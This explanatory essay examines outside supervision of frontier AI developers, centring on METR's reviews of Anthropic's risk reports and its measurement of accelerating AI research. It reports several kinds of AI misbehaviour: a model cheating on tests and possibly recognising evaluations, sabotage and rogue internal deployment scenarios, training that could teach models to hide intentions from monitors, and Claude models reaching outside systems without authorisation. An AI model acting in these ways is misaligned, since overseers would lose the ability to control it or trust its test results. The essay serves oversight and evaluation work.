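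Resident inspectors at nuclear plants have missed serious problems too. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Congress's auditors concluded in 2004 that the NRC had received inaccurate and incomplete information from both its inspections and its assessments of the operator. Inspectors had known about the acid deposits but had not recognised what they meant. The agency also considered the operator a good performer, which probably made the signs easier to dismiss.

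### Capture, rotation and cooling-off periods

Capture occurs when inspectors drift towards the views and interests of the people they inspect. Bennett distinguishes material capture, for example when an examiner hopes for a well-paid job at the bank, from cultural capture, which comes from constant contact with the bank's staff and respect for them. Neither requires bribery. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. One person told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job.

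Rotating inspectors is mainly a defence against cultural capture. The NRC (2022) limits residents to seven years at any one plant. It also discourages them from attending social events with plant employees and makes them disclose existing relationships. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues for bank-style oversight and recommends moving supervisors between institutions at least every five years. Rotation requires a steady supply of replacements, and the NRC formally monitors whether it can recruit and retain enough residents (NRC, *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment*, 2024).

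Cooling-off periods are meant to prevent material capture. Congress created one for banking in 2004 (12 U.S.C. § 1820(k)), and *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (Federal Register, 2005) sets out the agencies' joint rules. For one year after leaving the agency, a senior examiner may not accept pay from a bank they examined, whether as an employee, officer, director or consultant. Someone who breaks the rule can be banned from the industry for up to five years, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), though the head of the agency can grant a waiver.

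This restriction is narrow. It excludes junior examiners, and under the version at eCFR it applies only to those who served as the bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last twelve months at the agency. An examiner who moved to other work a year before leaving could join the bank immediately. The restriction also doesn't generally stop an examiner from going straight to a rival bank.

It is also unclear how much harm the revolving door does. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the explanation that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for bank jobs. The examiners' concern for the local economy mattered more, and a cooling-off period would not reduce that concern. This is one study of one kind of leniency, but it suggests that a ban on changing jobs should not be the main protection.

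AI evaluators would find both remedies harder to use. Bennett counts only three to six US companies at the frontier, so an evaluator who rotates will soon move to a direct competitor of the last host while still remembering that host's research plans. A cooling-off period long enough to protect those secrets could keep the evaluator away from much of the industry.

Horizontal examination, also on Wills's list, looks more promising. Supervisors look at the same issue across several institutions. For instance, one group could test how every developer monitors its internal agents while the resident teams stay where they are. Lenient residents would be easier to spot, and the public would get results it could compare. The ECB's visiting inspectors provide a similar check without requiring anyone to move permanently.

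### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks

Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), two Wharton professors, argued in the Wall Street Journal that bank supervision is the best framework for overseeing the most advanced AI developers. They point out that banks are too complex to govern by legislation alone and change too fast for a single approval. They propose a supervisor funded by industry fees, with leaders confirmed by the Senate and expert staff protected from daily political pressure.

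Bennett reaches a similar conclusion by asking why only nuclear power and finance have this kind of supervision. He answers that it is expensive, so it makes sense only where accidents are very damaging and there are few companies to watch. The US has 54 nuclear plants, eight banking groups under the fullest Federal Reserve supervision, and even fewer frontier AI developers. AI companies are also complex and change quickly. The comparison is strong on all these points, but Bennett doubts that supervisors need permanent desks at the companies. UK bank regulators generally manage without them, and he expects AI supervisors to need office space mainly for close work on model internals.

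The biggest difference is legal power. Hill points out that the evaluators Amodei proposed could investigate and report but not stop a company from training or releasing a model. If the company also chooses them, controls what they see and may ignore their conclusions, she thinks they look much like an internal compliance department. Wills would give an AI supervisor the power to prohibit, delay, modify or reverse a model's deployment. An evaluator without such powers depends on persuasion and publicity, though supervisors who have them may still act too late, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank.

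Publicity matters more in AI than in banking, because a bank examiner can force a change while keeping findings secret, but an AI evaluator who keeps findings secret gives up the main source of pressure on the company. Copying the confidentiality of bank supervision without its powers would therefore be a mistake. Payment also differs, because a bank that pays fees to a public supervisor doesn't get to choose its examiner. This matters because in an experiment in India, changing who chose and paid pollution auditors changed what they reported.

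Nuclear inspectors can also use the estimated chance of core damage, and bank examiners can use accepted measures of financial risk. AI has no settled equivalent, as Cotra complained. Bennett thinks this strengthens the case for supervision, because flexible judgement handles uncertainty better than fixed rules. He is probably right about rules, but relying on judgement without a common measure also makes capture harder to detect. Even bank examiners using the same scale disagreed sharply in the study by Agarwal and colleagues.

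AI systems are also harder to inspect. *Supervising what you cannot inspect* (Juneja and Sane, 2026) compares AI with a traditional bank scorecard for making decisions. The scorecard was a short list of factors with fixed weights, and a supervisor could trace each factor to the bank's documents and ask why it was there. An AI model has no such list, and it may change before the supervisor has finished studying it, so an inspection every four years would be useless.

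*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also draws on other industries, but uses them to grade how much confidence an audit can support. An audit at the first of its four levels typically takes a few weeks and relies on API access and limited private information. The second level takes at least months and adds partial access to the inner workings of key systems, extensive internal documents, staff interviews and some continuous monitoring. Readers would at least learn from these levels that a clean result from a short audit is weaker evidence than one from a long audit. But time and access don't always increase together. METR's first visit to Anthropic was about as long as a first-level audit, yet METR had access to systems that an API tester would never see.

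## METR's work at Anthropic, from reading reports to working inside

METR had been reading Anthropic's internal documents for about six months when it made that visit. Before then it had mostly tested finished models. The list of past work in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* begins in March 2023 with an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4 and an early Claude. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had "audited anything" or was providing meaningful oversight, though its later work at Anthropic came much closer to both.

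### Reading the company's case

On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft risk report on its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. A risk report is a developer's argument about how dangerous its models are and why its safeguards suffice. This one dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

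METR published its conclusions on 28 October. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team read the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team, samples of data from alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier internal ruling on how autonomous Opus 4 was. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions about how it had trained the model. To test the answers, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen them. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and although it noticed no substantial inconsistencies, a single interview is weak confirmation of Anthropic's answers.

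The checklist itself was more useful. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning Opus 4 writes out before it answers. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its reasoning, where monitors look for them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An evaluator with only API access could not have prompted that correction.

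METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could be doing simple misaligned reasoning by something like instinct, without putting it into words. The confidential material allowed METR to agree that the argument also covered Opus 4.1 and to tell readers that the redactions were reasonable, neither of which it could have concluded from the public version. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the company had scaled up training from one model to the next.

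METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) proposed doing such work regularly with several companies to assess the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

The next review, of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, began on 11 February 2026. This time METR received five passages missing from the public version, another draft of the internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Some answers reduced METR's uncertainty. For example, Anthropic had scanned the model's training tasks for incentives to seek power, and it told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Staff had then done a basic check of those tasks by hand, which made METR substantially less uncertain.

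Other doubts remained. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published on 12 March, METR objected that Opus 4.6 may have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as artificial. METR had also caught the model cheating in 19 runs of its own tests, compared with five for the previous version, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR's other major objection was that Anthropic's evidence for a limit on the model's abilities came mainly from a survey of 16 employees. More documents would not have helped much here, since Anthropic had not done the stronger tests METR wanted.

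METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is a sensible reason to be reassured, but it is available only after release and is much weaker evidence about a model that a company keeps for internal use.

Anthropic revised its report in response, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published reviews of both versions, so readers can see what the outside review changed. It recommends the review of the original version.

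### Testing safeguards and making an independent case

METR had recommended deliberate attacks on Anthropic's review processes, including its monitoring of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. It also thought Anthropic should extend that monitoring from 10% to nearly 100%. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*.

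None of the document reviews could have established the finding in that sentence. A reader of a risk report can judge whether the company's description of its monitoring supports its conclusion, but only someone who attacks the monitoring can find a fault that the company doesn't know about.

Between 16 February and 16 March METR also carried out a pilot assessment of four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It studied rogue deployment, in which AI agents run inside a company without its permission, and published the results in May 2026 as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a collection of METR's posts on the project, METR tested the companies' internal models with access to the models' written reasoning, reviewed non-public evidence, and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved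 which non-public evidence could appear in the public version.

The earlier reviews had followed an argument that Anthropic wrote, but this time METR chose which danger to assess and built the argument itself. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-made summary, gives the main finding that agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust. Because the assessment covered four companies, METR could also draw a conclusion about the industry, which access to Anthropic alone would not have allowed.

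METR meanwhile returned to the survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had used it again in a February risk report, this time as its main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development (R&D). METR started work on 6 March and published on 8 May. It received the survey questions, details of how Anthropic had followed up the answers, an internal review, and some results from the company's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research.

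Anthropic had asked staff in a survey whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was close to zero. Anthropic also told staff in the survey's opening line that it would use the results to help decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level. METR thought this might make staff somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled out the higher level.

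Five of the 16 had at first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them individually and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from the correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and in its original review it criticised Anthropic for counting the missing response as a no. METR saw no reason to think the follow-up had put strong pressure on anyone, though it based this on summaries alone.

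METR also found a gap in the reasoning. AI could also be dangerous if it greatly sped up research without doing all of it, for instance by running every experiment while people chose the direction. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged the company's evidence inadequate to show it. It based its agreement instead on its own tests and on the fact that for months nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of science.

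Anthropic could have vetoed this review but did not, which is some evidence that the veto was not meant to suppress criticism. METR was also free to tell the public throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. A veto can still make a reviewer more careful about what to write, and readers cannot detect that effect in the published text.

Over the summer, METR's involvement unexpectedly helped Anthropic find an incident it had missed, before METR had analysed anything. On 30 July Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be closed simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts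 for METR, staff discovered that their search had missed a set containing a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

On 14 August Anthropic published a new risk report in which it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". METR's review of that section came out on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced much deeper access, but the reviewers had started under the old terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight. The reviewers relied only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic again held a veto. The company redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during its check. They had less access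 than the February team, which had at least been able to test the report against answers to its own questions.

### The terms of 15 October 2026

Under the new arrangement, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the six can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic gave up its power to block METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It can still require METR to redact some sensitive material.

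METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it takes free model access and usage credits from Anthropic and other developers, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In August it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so it can operate without a fee from Anthropic, though it still needs Anthropic's permission to work inside the company.

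The table compares Anthropic's control over what METR published at each stage.

| METR's work | Dates | Anthropic's control over the text | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of pilot sabotage report | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | Check before publication, under a confidentiality agreement | Nothing |
| Review of Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 11 February to 12 March 2026 | Veto and redaction | METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about training |
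| Frontier Risk Report | Assessment from 16 February to 16 March 2026 | Approval of its non-public evidence | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report says so |
| Review of research-automation section | 6 March to 8 May 2026 | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Review of misalignment section | Published 20 October 2026 | Veto and redaction | Minor edits after Anthropic's feedback |
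| Work by the six-person team | From 15 October 2026 | Redaction, but no veto over conclusions | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the first large report |

Losing the veto made little difference to Anthropic, since it had never used it on these reviews. Its power to redact is now more important. When METR mainly read documents that Anthropic had prepared for it, Anthropic had little to remove. A team with access to internal data will base its conclusions on facts the company has never written up for outsiders, and many of those will be commercially sensitive. Deeper access can therefore make a report better informed but harder for readers to check.

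Even so, METR can now conclude more. In May it could say that Anthropic had not proved its case on automated research, but it had to rely on public evidence for its own view. In November it had extensive internal data when it reviewed the August report's section on the same subject. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

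### The other evaluators, and one that is also a customer

METR's reviews do not cover all of Anthropic's safety work. In May METR said it lacked expertise in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and both of its reviews of the August report dealt with other subjects. Yet The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that the most serious disclosure in that report concerned biological and chemical weapons. For eleven months, filters meant to stop models from helping with such weapons were not running on contractors' conversations.

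SecureBio, the biological-risk specialist among Anthropic's evaluators, makes the Virology Capabilities Test. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists it among the three public biology benchmarks that developers use most. Scores on a benchmark like this are easy to compare between companies and over time, but they measure what a model knows and would not show that somebody had left a filter off. An evaluator needs access to the company's systems or records to find that out.

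On 18 September Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would embed evaluators, led by its AI business, Faculty. They will assess alignment, test safeguards and attack new models to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work, far more than METR's $71 million.

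But Accenture is also a customer, with the largest deployment of Claude Code of any company, and Anthropic will pay it directly for its evaluation work, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. By the usual definition, a third-party evaluator neither builds nor buys the system. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, published the same day as the Accenture deal, rules out evaluators that have other significant business with the developer. Accenture fails both tests. Anthropic's own criteria, published a month later, say evaluators should not hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets these is arguable, but a firm that uses Claude Code so widely would find it awkward to report that Claude was unsafe.

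Anthropic accepts part of the criticism. It says that money for evaluators should come from a pooled fund or from government, and that it is paying Accenture itself because neither source exists yet. It also argues that Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI will inform the evaluations, and that Anthropic remains responsible for safety whoever does the checking. This is a fair answer about the fee, but it doesn't address the other relationship, because Accenture would still be a major customer even if a government paid for all its evaluation work.

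METR has no such contract, but its independence has critics too. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The comparison is reasonable, though METR's blunt verdict in May suggests that its reviews can still be critical. Gyges also says that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. A team of six partly answers the complaint about numbers, but the complaint about authority is still valid.

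## How METR measured the speed of research at Anthropic over time

In its November report on Anthropic, METR examined whether the company's models are improving faster than they used to, and whether AI is the reason. To answer these questions, METR needed results for models from early 2024 and late 2026 that it could put on the same scale, but few AI tests stay useful for that long.

### Why scores from different years are hard to compare

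Evaluators have to keep replacing tests because the questions leak and the tests saturate, meaning that models score close to the maximum. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Scores on a harder replacement can't be compared with scores on the old test.

An agent may also do much better if the tester gives it good scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps), more attempts or a bigger budget. If an evaluator spends $5 per task on last year's model and $500 on this year's, some of the apparent progress comes from the extra money. In July 2026 Tom Cunningham of METR surveyed ways to compare agents whose performance changes with spending.

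### Joining many tests into one scale

Schools have a similar problem when pupils sit different exams. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, makes their results comparable, and Epoch AI applies it to AI models in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The core of the method is one formula:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability and D is the test's difficulty. The steepness, α, sets how quickly scores rise as ability passes the test's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%.

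Suppose α is 1 and a new model has an ability of 3, where the old one had 2:

| Test | Difficulty (D) | Old model (C = 2) | New model (C = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | 88% | 95% |
| Medium | 2 | 50% | 73% |
| Hard | 4 | 12% | 27% |

The same improvement adds 7 points on the easy test, 23 on the medium one and 15 on the hard one. Someone who followed only the easy test would think progress had nearly stopped.

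The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out abilities and difficulties from scores, and this links tests given at different times. The old model scored 88% on the easy test, which puts that test 2 units below its ability, and 12% on the hard test, which puts that test 2 units above. The tests are therefore 4 units apart. If the new model takes only the hard test and scores 27%, its ability must be 1 unit below that test's difficulty, or 3 on the easy test's scale. An evaluator can then compare the two models even though the new one never took the easy test. Epoch AI does this for 41 benchmarks, using every model that has taken more than one of them, and estimates all the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses together.

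The method is most vulnerable to errors in the scores of the model that connects the tests. Suppose some of the hard questions had leaked, and the old model scored 27% on the hard test instead of 12%. The hard test would then seem to have a difficulty of 3, and the new model's 27% would give it an ability of 2, so the scale would show no progress. One such error does less damage when there are many overlapping results.

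The units are arbitrary, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores the same. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The scale has no maximum, and a model that scored 300 would not be "twice as capable" as GPT-5. A single number also doesn't show differences between skills, so a specialised model can get a low score despite being excellent in its field.

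The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by Ho and colleagues, proposes using the index to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress, including any caused by AI automating its own development. They look for a single date at which the trend becomes steeper. Epoch AI concedes that a real acceleration might be more gradual, in which case other methods would work better.

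### METR's time horizons

METR already had its own scale with a more natural unit, the 50% time horizon. A model's horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with 170 research and software tasks. METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures, then finds the task length at which the chance of success is one half. The paper estimated a horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

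The tasks soon became too easy for the models. In January 2026 METR released version 1.1, with 228 tasks. It had added 73 and must have dropped 15. Most of the revised time horizons were within the old estimates' margins of error, though the growth trend looked slightly different. In its February progress report, METR wrote that even the larger set was nearly saturated and that it would have to design longer tasks.

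In March METR said it had corrected a mistake in its fitting method's regularisation, a technique that discourages extreme estimates. The correction cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which would reduce a ten-hour horizon to eight, but had less effect on earlier models. Such changes can affect the newest models most because they fail so few of the tasks. METR has little data near the task length at which these models would succeed 50% of the time, so their estimates depend more on the assumed shape of the curve.

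METR posts new results on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where version 1.1 is still current. The page covers public models, sometimes well after their release, and METR skips some for lack of capacity. The page is useful for following the industry, but it can't show whether research is speeding up inside a company whose staff use unreleased models.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

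METR worked on the Anthropic assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, starting two months before the employee-like terms of 15 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. Anthropic gave METR free tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of a model, and METR used most of them to analyse data.

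METR saw metrics from pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and from the reinforcement learning that follows, as well as how much computing power Anthropic used for each. It also saw benchmark scores for internal models, the company's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts of a future model's results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of this access as "unprecedented". (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR also reviewed data on headcount and staff use of AI.

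Anthropic could still refuse individual requests, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more than it had expected. METR did not ask for or receive a chance to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them and could not run its own tests to check whether the company had tried equally hard with old and new models.

The published case relies mostly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. A reference page titled *Epoch AI* describes an Anthropic index that covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. Few results connect the internal and public data, so Anthropic's scores are not comparable with Epoch's. Internal tests are less likely to leak onto the internet, but outsiders can't recalculate the index or check whether a few unusual results are distorting the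 link between old and new tests.

### How a ratio of slopes works

To estimate how much the pace changed, an analyst plots each model's score against its date. An unreleased model has no launch date, but METR knew when most Anthropic employees could first use it. The analyst then divides the slope of the trend after a chosen date by the slope before it. If scores rose by 10 points a year before that date and by 19 points a year after it, the ratio is 1.9.

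That is METR's main estimate for the period since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the old pace, in about one year. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that this interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not METR's choice of which models to include.

The ratio doesn't depend on the scale's units, because tripling every score would triple both slopes and leave the ratio at 1.9. But it does depend on how the scale spaces easy and hard tests. If the hardest tests are closer together than the index assumes, so that the recent gain is about 13 points rather than 19, the ratio falls to 1.3, even though the models' answers are the same. METR tried several assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, most of which fitted the data about equally well, and got ratios from 1.1, which is barely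 an acceleration, to 2.9. This range is a better guide to the uncertainty than the confidence interval.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores misleading. The published evidence does not show which explanation is right. For readers interested in the whole industry, the lower figure deserves considerable weight.

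A single leap can also look like a faster trend. If scores kept rising by 10 points a year but one exceptional model added another 9, they would rise 19 points that year, although the usual pace had not changed. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit this explanation, with the leap at Anthropic's Mythos model. He argues that the internal models rule it out, and says that adding recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Brinsa is more cautious, writing that the newer models made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump. That caution seems right, since there is only a year of data after the change.

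AI progress had also accelerated before October 2025. In April 2026 Epoch AI reported that three of four measures of AI progress, including its own index and METR's time horizons, had sped up relative to a straight trend from 2023 onwards. It linked this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, though several other curves fitted the data almost as well. The first reasoning models came out in late 2024, during METR's baseline period, so the baseline pace was probably already fast by the standards of 2023.

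METR considered evidence beyond the index, some of which it could not publish. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The team said that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised it. The estimate doesn't mean that the models became twice as useful, or that they improved as quickly at work where the hard part is deciding what to do.

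### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The slope alone can't show why Anthropic sped up. AI could have been helping its researchers, or the company could have hired more people, bought more chips or happened to find a good idea. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. METR thought that factors besides AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

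On the simplest reading, this means that if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. But the 80% is a subjective estimate that METR called substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

In interviews, one researcher said that staff used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea could take up to two days, and that with AI's help they now test many more. Another said that hiring was probably the largest factor in the speed of research. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

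Even if the staff were right about their own work, the company would not be progressing 12 times faster. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half spent writing code and half waiting for models to train. If coding becomes 12 times faster, it takes about 4 days instead of 50. Training still takes 50 days, so the whole project takes about 54 days, which is only about 1.8 times faster. Some of the extra experiments that faster coding allows will also lead nowhere.

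Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from the amount of code instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output, assuming a line of code was as useful as before. That assumption could easily be wrong, because AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same job. Kwa says other people at METR disagree with his modelling and conclusion. His estimate is also of researchers' output, which can double without models improving twice as fast.

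METR's staff do not seem to have set out to find a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that they had not expected one, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent research from accelerating further over the next year. This may be the assessment's most important conclusion for anyone deciding how quickly to regulate AI, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

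### What Anthropic removed, and why

Anthropic's redactions covered most of the key evidence, so METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. It adds that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to leave out. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) highlights one withheld item, the forecasts of how future models will score.

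The table is valuable because it shows readers which kinds of evidence are missing, but it can't show how strong that evidence was. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Another scientist with the same data might reasonably have reached a different conclusion. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

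Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, conceded on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but defended the redactions, saying the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up.

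This is a serious reason to redact evidence about training methods. If AI progress is dangerously fast, helping every developer match the fastest one would increase the danger. The argument is weaker for forecasts of benchmark scores, which would show competitors what scores Anthropic expects but not necessarily how it plans to reach them. Anthropic was also protecting its commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which of the two motives decided a given redaction.

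Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the company invited METR in while preparing for a stock market flotation that could be the largest share sale ever. During METR's assessment, Amodei also called for the industry to slow down. A doubling of the pace might attract investors and alarm regulators, so it is hard to say which result would have suited Anthropic best. The published conclusion was still awkward for a company whose chief executive wanted slower progress.

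Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting any report. He also suggests that Congress obtain the full version, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would let officials check METR's reasoning, and competitors would not see the evidence if officials kept it confidential.

### "By less than a factor of 2"

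Anthropic had already said publicly, in its August 2026 risk report, that its leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the finished models do. METR had recommended in May that Anthropic report more evidence of this kind.

METR could compare that sentence with the unredacted report. It calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was therefore true, but a reader would naturally have imagined a figure well below two. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

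Anthropic also expressed less certainty in the private version than in the public one. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. The public version gave the estimate without mentioning that possibility, and only someone who had seen both versions could have told readers about the omission. Anthropic did let METR publish the 1.97 figure, so readers can compare a specific number with the company's wording.

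The two organisations disagreed less about the cause. Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had not caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed it had since become a key factor in keeping progress fast. METR's later estimate for October shows a broadly similar pattern.

A factor of two matters because it is part of the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's safety policy. METR found it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed this threshold, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. In November, Cotra wrote that, based on her reading of the policy and her METR colleagues' report, Anthropic had already crossed it. Both views could be right, since Anthropic could have crossed the threshold between July and November.

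### The threshold Anthropic declared met on 10 November

The wording of the threshold did not change during this argument. Anthropic lists version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls a voluntary framework, as in effect since 8 July. Under the policy, the company can meet the threshold with a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Alternatively, it can observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress. For a doubling to count:

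- Models must improve as much in one year as they would in two years at the baseline pace. Doubling the productivity of researchers is not enough.
- The new pace must be compared both with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
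- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

METR's estimate of about two is not conclusive by itself. METR measured progress against Anthropic's record from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy requires a baseline without significant AI help. If AI was already speeding up research a little in 2025, METR's baseline is too fast for this purpose and its ratio is too low. If Anthropic happened to have a slow period before late 2025, the ratio is too high.

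Anthropic announced its decision in the legal documents for its share sale. In the first version, filed on 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, three days before METR published, Anthropic added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

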